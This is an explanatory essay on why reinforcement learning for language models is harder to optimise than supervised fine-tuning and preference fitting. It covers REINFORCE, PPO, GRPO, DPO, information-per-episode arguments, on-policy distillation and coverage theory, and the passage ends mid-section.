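# Why reinforcement learning is harder to optimise than learning from demonstrations and preferences, and when it does better

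## How a model learns from demonstrations, from preferences and from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a numerical score called the reward measures how well the attempt went, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers developed RL methods on games, simulated robots and control problems. Developers of large language models now use them as one of three ways to shape a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to continue text from a large corpus. The other two ways are to train the model to imitate answers that people have written and to train it on people's rankings of answers.

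Of the three, RL has a reputation for being the hardest to get working. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called a common form of RL for language models "complex and often unstable" and designed a method that avoids it. RL is attractive because its target can go beyond what a person can demonstrate or judge. For example, a program passes or fails its tests regardless of who wrote it. How hard RL is to optimise, and when this advantage outweighs the difficulty, depends a good deal on what each kind of training signal contains.

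A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a digit. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In RL terms this makes it a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

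$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A small, imaginary model is given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and has to reply with exactly three digits. Of the 1,000 possible answers, from 000 to 999, only 408 is correct. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to 4 as the first digit, 0.1 to 0 as the second digit once it has written 4, and 0.2 to 8 as the third digit once it has written 40. Its pass rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 100.

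### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to each token of a demonstrated answer. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities and averages the result over a data set D of prompts and answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

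SFT uses essentially the same loss as pretraining, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out. The two differ in their data, which in SFT are a curated set of answers to prompts.

In the example, a person writes 408. The loss is 0.69 for the first digit, 2.30 for the second and 1.61 for the third, for a total of 4.61. Half of the total comes from the second digit, where the model is furthest from the target. An update raises the probability of 4 in first place, 0 in second and 8 in third, and lowers the combined probability of the other nine digits in each place. One demonstration therefore corrects all three positions at once, even if the model would never have produced 408 by itself.

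The loss has no term for quality, however. If the person had slipped and written 418, training would have pushed towards 418 by the same rule. Rafailov and colleagues give a less artificial example. A language model ought to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies on the subject, as it would if it faithfully imitated the whole population.

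### Preferences

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one the judge prefers. To collect them, developers typically sample several answers from the fine-tuned model and ask people to rank them. Wang and colleagues put the usual number at four to nine per prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

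A statistical model of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If 408 has a score of 2 and 418 a score of 0, the formula predicts that judges will choose 408 about 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. Under this model, rankings can therefore establish that one answer is better than another but not that either is good. A judge who has to choose between 407 and 007 may well pick 407 because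 it is closer to the correct answer, and the label then moves the model towards a wrong answer. Even a label that prefers 408 to 418 gives no information about the other 998 candidates.

Developers can use the pairs in two ways. The older way is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, and its parameters φ minimise the negative log-probability that the formula above gives to the judges' actual choices:

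$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

RL then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The two stages together are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it has seen:

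$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of the distance.

The newer way skips both the reward model and RL. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about the objective just given, that its best possible policy has an exact formula:

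$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible answer, which is easy for 1,000 three-digit strings and hopeless for paragraphs of text. But the formula can also run backwards, to give the reward in terms of the policy: r equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone, cancels out of that difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $\rho_\theta(y)$ stands for the ratio of the policy's probability for answer y to the reference's probability for it, the loss is:

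$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance that a judge prefers 408 to 418 is 50%. Each update raises the probability of 408 relative to that of 418. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of 408 and halving that of 418 raises the implied chance only to about 53%, so training continues to widen the gap. The loss gives the pair less weight as the implied chance rises, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

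The word "preferences" therefore covers two different kinds of training. DPO and its relatives are supervised learning. They fit the model to fixed pairs with a classification loss, and the model never generates its own responses during training. RLHF is RL whose reward comes from human judgement. Comparing RL with learning from preferences therefore means comparing it with direct fitting, as in DPO. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in single-turn dialogue. However, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites several later comparisons in which RLHF did better.

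### Reward

RL needs only a score for each episode, an episode being one complete attempt from the prompt to the last token. The score may come from a reward model. It may also come from a check such as a unit test, a proof checker or the result of a game, in which case the reward is verifiable. In the example the check compares the answer with 408 and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The objective is the expected reward:

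$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, J is simply the pass rate. To improve it, the training procedure needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Two things stand in the way. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the reward arrives from outside the model, so there is no derivative to follow from the score back to the parameters. A standard identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, removes both obstacles:

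$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own answers, so it can be estimated by sampling. The procedure draws an answer, obtains its reward, computes the direction that would make that answer more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. It uses only the value of the reward, so it works however the reward was produced. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named the method REINFORCE and proved that, with the same learning rate for every parameter, the average update points along the true gradient. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi$ the score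 function, so the method is also called the "score-function estimator".

The guarantee covers the average only; a single update can point almost anywhere. Suppose the check returned 11 for the correct answer and 10 for the rest. The best policy would be the same and so would the average gradient, yet every sampled answer, right or wrong, would now receive a strong push upwards, and the small difference that matters would show only after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the sampled answer, and to multiply by r − b instead of r. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

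$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The usual baseline b is the current policy's expected reward. The difference r − b then estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action did than the policy does on average. At a pass rate of 0.01, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.99 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.01.

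A baseline can also vary within an answer. The value of a point in the answer is the expected reward from there onwards. In the example, the model's own probabilities give values of 0.01 before the first digit, 0.02 after 4, 0.2 after 40 and 1 after 408. The advantage of a digit is the change in value it brings, so the three correct digits have advantages of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.8. If the model writes 418, the value rises from 0.01 to 0.02, then drops to 0 and stays there, so with exact values only the second digit has a negative advantage. Plain REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for all three digits by the same final reward of 0, although the first and last digits were right. The exact values aren't available in training, so a second network, the value model or critic, has to learn them from the same end-of-episode scores.

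Two refinements of REINFORCE dominate work on language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several update steps on each batch of episodes. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside that range in one round. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

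Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tried their method with and without it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. The average was 0.82 with the clipping range given above. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was −0.39, because training left the policy far worse than random on one task.

GRPO does without a value model, which saves considerable memory and computation because that model is often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a value model may be hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one is scored. In the version of GRPO with one score per answer, however, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If the example model makes eight attempts and one is correct, all three digits get an advantage of +2.65 in the correct answer and −0.38 in each wrong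 one. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, all the attempts fail in 92% of groups of eight. They would still all fail in 53% of groups of 64, the number of answers *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question.

### Fixed targets and self-made data

Written as updates, the methods look much alike. *DeepSeekMath* and the survey by Wang and colleagues both show that each takes the gradient of the log-probability of some answer and multiplies it by a weight. Leaving out clipping and penalties, they compare as follows:

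| Method | Where the answers come from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of demonstrations | 1 |
| DPO | A fixed set of ranked pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, equally negative for the rejected one; shrinks as the policy orders the pair correctly |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | The current policy | Reward minus baseline |
| GRPO | Groups of answers from the current policy | Reward minus group mean, divided by group standard deviation |

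The source of the answers a model trains on matters as much as their weights. *DeepSeekMath* tested this by training a model of 1.3 billion parameters in two ways, both of which gave weight 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. One used a fixed set of answers sampled from the SFT model, while the other sampled new answers from the policy as it changed. The two performed about equally early in training, when the policy still resembled the SFT model, but later the new answers gave clearly better results on both benchmarks. Training on the policy's own answers can therefore improve results, but it also makes RL a different kind of problem.

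Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare RL to walking around with a mobile phone in search of reception. The signal bar shows how good the current spot is, but it doesn't show where a better one is. In supervised learning, the learner would get a list of places with the best spot in each. This list of examples and targets is fixed before learning begins, so the learner's errors don't affect what it sees next. An RL learner has no such list, so it must choose where to stand, and what it can find out depends on where it has gone. A language model's prompts may be fixed, but it learns from answers it produces itself, and each update changes which answers it will produce in the next round.

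Barto and Dietterich also observe that a supervised problem can be converted into an RL problem, but generally not the reverse. Anyone who has the demonstration 408 can hide it and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which turns an easy supervised task into a harder RL task with the same solution. Converting in the other direction requires finding the highest-scoring answer, because the scoring rule does not contain it. The search involves trying worse answers too, since an answer is best only in comparison with others. A pass-or-fail check reduces the need for comparison a little, because once an answer scores 1, no other answer can score higher. With a graded reward, a learner that scores 0.7 can find out whether an untried answer would score 0.9 only by making more attempts.

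## The case that a reward carries too little information

The number of attempts a learner needs depends on how much it learns from each one, which information theory measures in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. By this measure, a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information, and several researchers attribute RL's inefficiency to this.

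### Bits per answer

Suppose a task has one correct answer and the model's pass rate is p. A demonstration names the answer to which the model had given probability p, so it teaches up to $-\log_2 p$ bits. A check reveals only whether the model's own attempt was right. A pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, called the binary entropy:

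$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The imaginary model that multiplies 17 by 24 correctly once in 100 attempts would get 6.64 bits from the demonstration 408, which is the SFT loss of 4.61 converted from natural logarithms to base 2. The check would give it an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. A pass also gives 6.64 bits, but only one attempt in 100 passes, and each failure gives only 0.0145 bits.

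| Pass rate | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, one demonstration carries about as much information as 92,000 attempts. At 9 in 10, an attempt seems to carry more information than a demonstration by the same formulas, but anyone who has the demonstration can compute the reward as well, and by then little is left to learn. Little of the training also happens in the middle of the range if every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 would then use four-fifths of its computing to reach 1 in 10, and below that rate a demonstration carries at least seven times as much information as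 an attempt. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play, stayed near the most informative pass rate by playing against itself, which kept its chance of winning at about one half.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, tests the prediction in 60 small training runs in which the learner had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The blogger expected a learner shown the answer to need the same number of episodes whatever the size of N, and a learner told only "right" or "wrong" to need a number of episodes proportional to N. The blogger reports that the results matched. The task gives the learner no basis for an informed guess, so it shows the disadvantage of learning from reward at its largest.

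### Bits per token

An attempt also takes more compute to produce than a label, because the model has to generate it. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this in his comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, the next token of a text provides at most about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters, or $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits of storage, and $10^{13}$ tokens of training data, which also gives 3 bits per token.

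For RL, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem and whose second wrote about 23,000. One pass-or-fail reward at the end of such an episode gives the model less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For programming and research tasks that would take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that the model would generate a million tokens per episode, and so receive less than 1 bit per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

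Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A model may learn less than the signal contains, and the shortfall may differ between the two kinds of training. A graded reward could also raise the limit for RL. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about, whereas the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is not. He still thinks that a ratio near a million is large enough to matter in practice.

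For the most common RL methods the ceiling has a proof. It appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, wrote with colleagues at the company in 2025. The REINFORCE update for one episode is a product G = S · A. S is the gradient of the episode's log-probability and A is the advantage. S may contain billions of numbers, but they depend only on the model and on what it happened to write. How the task scores answers affects nothing except A. Whatever the update reveals about the unknown reward function R must therefore pass through a single number:

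$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here, I is the mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With a pass-or-fail reward and a known baseline, B is 2 and the bound is one bit, regardless of the model's size or the answer's length. Schulman limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. An RL system that also learned to predict what it observes might extract much more information from an episode.

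If RL supplies so few bits, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each of its weight matrices. The rank sets how thin they are. RL on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most 320,000 bits. Even at rank 1, LoRA adds 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the experiment, which should be more than enough to store those bits. Rank-1 LoRA performed as well as training all the model's parameters, but in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank versions fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

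### What the bits are about

The experiment confirms the count, but it also makes it harder to conclude from the count that RL must be weak. The 320,000 bits are 40 kilobytes, about the size of 7,000 words of plain text, and everything the model learned about mathematics in that run came from them.

A reward can be useful despite carrying little information, because some bits matter more to the task than others. To predict text well, a model has to learn spelling, names, the habits of particular writers and which of two synonyms comes next. Almost none of this affects whether a proof is valid or a program runs. A written solution to a mathematics problem also mixes such details with the reasoning that makes it correct. A reward's single bit records only whether the attempt succeeded, which is exactly what the trainer wants to improve.

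*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in terms of signal and noise. With k attempts per prompt, the reward supplies k·H(p) bits, and the rest of what the model wrote is noise for the task. The reward separates the two because features that affect success correlate with high reward, while the others occur in good and bad answers alike, so their effects cancel over many samples. A demonstration has no score, so SFT cannot distinguish its useful features from its accidental ones and has to store both.

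If that is right, RL should need far less storage than SFT to learn the same skill. Morris and colleagues built a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single trainable parameter and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school-level word problems. The model solved 76% of the problems before this training. With 13 trainable parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, RL raised this to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

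Part of the rise from 76% may come from learning the expected answer format, since another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88% on these problems in a different set-up. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the same model rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL could change 13 parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Small updates helped large models much more than small models, and Qwen models more than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the evidence is from mathematics.

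On this account, RL is efficient when the starting model is only a few bits away from the behaviour that the reward favours. It would then produce large gains in few updates, as it often does with strong language models. The account also implies that RL should fail at anything that requires many bits. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took in some $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits during pretraining. At one bit per episode, an RL run would need 30 trillion episodes to supply as many, whereas Thinking Machines Lab puts the whole training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an RL-trained relative of DeepSeek-R1, at 5.3 million episodes. RL could not teach a model English at that rate, and an untrained model would learn even more slowly, because its pass rate would be so low that hardly any episode would supply even a thousandth of a bit.

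According to this reply, the arithmetic is right but does not support the conclusion drawn from it. Ord comes close to this view when he asks how RL can have succeeded at all. He guesses that the shortage of bits limits how broadly a model improves rather than how good it becomes at a particular skill. Pretraining on everything people write about produced abilities that developers had not aimed for, whereas RL improves the skills they choose to reward. DeepMind's game-playing agents, an early example, far surpassed people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another.

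### Comparisons carry one bit too

Human preferences can help test whether RL is hard to run because rewards carry little information. A label on a pair of answers has two possible values, so it too carries at most one bit. If judges prefer 408 to 418 in 88% of cases, each label carries 0.53 bits. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, which together carry at most $\log_2 9!$, or 18.5, bits, about half a bit per pair. Since each answer may be hundreds of tokens long, preference data carry as little information per token as many rewards do.

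Yet fitting preferences directly, as in DPO, is easy, whereas RLHF has the complexity and instability that Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to avoid. Both methods can start from the same labelled pairs. The reward model in RLHF cannot contain more information about the judges than those pairs do, so a lack of information cannot explain why RLHF is harder to run.

Preference data can be more informative than a pass-or-fail check, because a judge can still say which of two wrong answers is better. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, a check carries almost no information, but a comparison may carry close to a full bit. If a person or a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, they also serve as demonstrations. Neither point helps explain why RLHF is harder than DPO, because RLHF can use the same comparisons.

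*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DPO as turning pairwise preferences into a reward for every token, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for that token. These token rewards add up to the score of the whole answer, but they only spread the information in the preference labels over more numbers. Adding information would require a judgement on each token from an outside source.

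### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation does that. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Ordinarily the teacher writes the answers and the student learns from them by SFT. In the on-policy version the student writes the answers, as in RL, and the teacher states how probable it would have found each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which Kevin Lu wrote with colleagues in 2025, sets the advantage of each token to

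$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On average, this equals the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher, so training reduces that divergence at the points the student reaches.

Suppose the student answers 418 to the multiplication problem. It gave the three digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.2. The advantages are +0.67, −3.40 and 0, so the update encourages the right first digit, strongly discourages the wrong second one and leaves the third alone. Under GRPO, with one pass among eight attempts, all three digits would have had an advantage of −0.38. Lu's example from a real model shows the same pattern. The teacher penalised the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

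The method needs little new code. If an RL program already penalises drift from a reference model, replacing that model with the teacher can be a one-line change. Scoring an answer takes a single pass through the teacher, and it can begin before the answer is finished.

On-policy distillation can take much less computation than RL. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares the two on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In a replication, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The lab estimated that more SFT on the teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, though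 it extrapolated from a shorter run.

Another of its experiments isolates the training signal better. The researchers trained a base model by RL, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had needed 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so in total it used 50 to 100 times less computation.

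Both procedures trained on the model's own samples and ended at about the same policy, so a richer signal evidently lets training reach that policy with much less computation. However, the comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the policy, which RL had already done before distillation began. In Lu's interpretation, RL uses most of its computation on search and little on the updates themselves, while distillation can skip the intermediate strategies and learn the final one directly.

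It is less clear whether the advantage comes from the number of scored tokens. Thinking Machines Lab had reasoned that supervised training supplies bits in proportion to the length of an answer, but experiments in 2026 suggest that most of those bits are redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) froze a set of student answers to one problem and scored only the first 128, 512 or more tokens of each, up to 7,168. Scoring beyond 1,024 tokens added little accuracy. Later tokens were informative too, since training on any one block of 1,024 tokens closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher within that block. But it also closed between 47% and 70% of the gap in blocks that received no scores, so the student learns largely the same thing from different parts of an answer. Yao and colleagues then cut answers off at random lengths,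 which slightly improved accuracy in mathematics with about 45% of the usual compute per update.

Scoring fewer tokens can even help. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports that, with a fixed number of updates, a small student reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of its tokens and 30.2% when trained on all of them. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on a single token per answer. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 8.7% on three sets of competition problems before training and 27.5% after ordinary on-policy distillation. Training on one randomly chosen token per answer raised the average to 15.6%. Training on only the token that the teacher favoured most strongly relative to the student raised it to 29.0%, even though this student was further from its teacher overall after training than before.

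That last result relies on more computation and information than it appears to. The teacher must score every token to find the most favoured one, and singling out one position among 4,000 can itself convey up to 12 bits. Liu and colleagues' claim that sparse scoring matched or beat the full version for all nine pairs of models also depends on using the best of several selection rules for each pair. The random choice is the fairer test, and it kept a little over a third of the gain. The student still had to write every answer in full, which accounts for most of the computation. Together, these experiments indicate that a learner benefits from knowing where in an answer it went wrong, but needs feedback on far fewer than all the tokens.

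Distillation also needs a good teacher. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy that maximises the distillation objective is the teacher itself, although a student may overtake its teacher before reaching that optimum, as some of theirs did. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it reasons in ways compatible with the student's and has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

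RL can supply such abilities in a small model first. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, use a method that runs RL on a small model, then scores a larger student's tokens by how much RL raised or lowered their probability in the small model. They kept only the 10% of positions in each answer where the small model's predictions had changed most. In seven of eight settings, this worked better than scoring every position, and in the other it did equally well. The larger model gets a dense signal without its own RL run, but the small model still has to learn from one reward per episode.

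## The case that rare success is the obstacle

Many researchers attribute the difficulty of RL to how rarely models succeed at hard tasks. A model that fails every attempt gets the same reward each time, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from. The model has to succeed by chance before the reward can improve it, and on a hard task this rarely happens.

### The combination lock

Theorists illustrate the problem with a combination lock. Suppose a lock has 20 up-or-down switches and opens for only one setting. A learner that sets the switches at random needs $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, attempts on average to open it. Keeping a list of failed settings would roughly halve that number, but one more switch would double it again. The reward is 0 whether one switch is wrong or all 20 are, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer, whereas a single demonstration gives it the whole setting.

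This explanation overlaps with the one based on bits, since a reward that is almost always 0 carries almost no information. But they lead to different predictions at moderate pass rates. A model that succeeds half the time still gets only one bit for an answer of 10,000 tokens. If RL is hard for lack of bits, that should be a severe handicap, but if RL is hard because success is rare, the model should learn quite easily.

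### What the starting model has to cover

A lock is an extreme case, because trying one setting reveals nothing about the others. Most real tasks have more structure, but structure does not always help. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) considers tasks where the value of acting optimally is a weighted sum of known features, and the best action in each situation beats every other by at least a fixed margin. Some of these tasks still require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the learner must reach each situation through its own actions. If it could start from any situation it chose, it would need exponentially fewer samples.

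Language models have an advantage here, because the situation is simply the text so far, and a developer can restart a model from any piece of text. They also start with a great deal of knowledge. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how much this knowledge helps with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

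Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model to get a good one. If the penalty is small, the coefficient is about 100 for the imaginary model that multiplies 17 by 24 correctly once in 100 attempts, and about a million for a learner that sets the 20 switches at random.

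Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of answers an algorithm has to score from the number it has to generate. Methods that only sample from the current policy can need about as many scores as the coverage coefficient. An algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar answers can work with far fewer. The number it needs depends on how many features describe an answer, however poor the starting model's coverage is.

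The number of answers generated cannot be similarly reduced. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task that has one hidden good answer. An algorithm can either search through possible policies until one favours that answer, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or draw answers from the starting model until the good one appears. With many features and a small KL penalty, the number of answers it generates is therefore at least of the order of the coverage coefficient, unless it scores an eighth or more of all possible answers.

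Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs few scores and runs in time polynomial in the coverage coefficient. Good coverage by the starting model is therefore enough to avoid exponential running time, and no better exploration method can avoid it without that coverage. The proofs apply to a simplified model, equivalent to a network in which only the last layer can change.

Exploring within an answer may further reduce the computation needed. If a starting model gives each of 20 correct choices a probability of one half, the coefficient is 2 for each choice but about a million for the whole sequence. Foster and colleagues show that step-by-step exploration can replace the coefficient for whole answers with one for single tokens, provided that known features predict the value of a partial answer. This would not help with a true combination lock, because a partly entered combination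 gives no clue to whether it is right.

The coefficient depends on the single worst-covered answer, which makes it a blunt measure. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coverage profile instead:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile compares a policy π that does the task well with the starting model $\hat\pi$. It is the share of π's answers that are at least N times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under π. Chen and colleagues prove that a low share is necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For GRPO, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

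They also argue that pretraining prepares a model for RL because training on next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect. Coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss. The loss on a whole answer grows with its length, but in their graph-reasoning experiments coverage did not worsen with length. In one experiment, coverage got worse even as the model's distance from the data kept shrinking, so the best predictor of text is not always the best starting point for RL.

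### A gradient that shrinks with the pass rate

Rare success slows learning even for a model that does not have to search. With a pass-or-fail reward, RL maximises the pass rate p. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, maximises log p instead. Calculus relates their gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

The RL gradient points in the same direction as the maximum-likelihood gradient but is p times as long, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.001, it is a thousandth as long.

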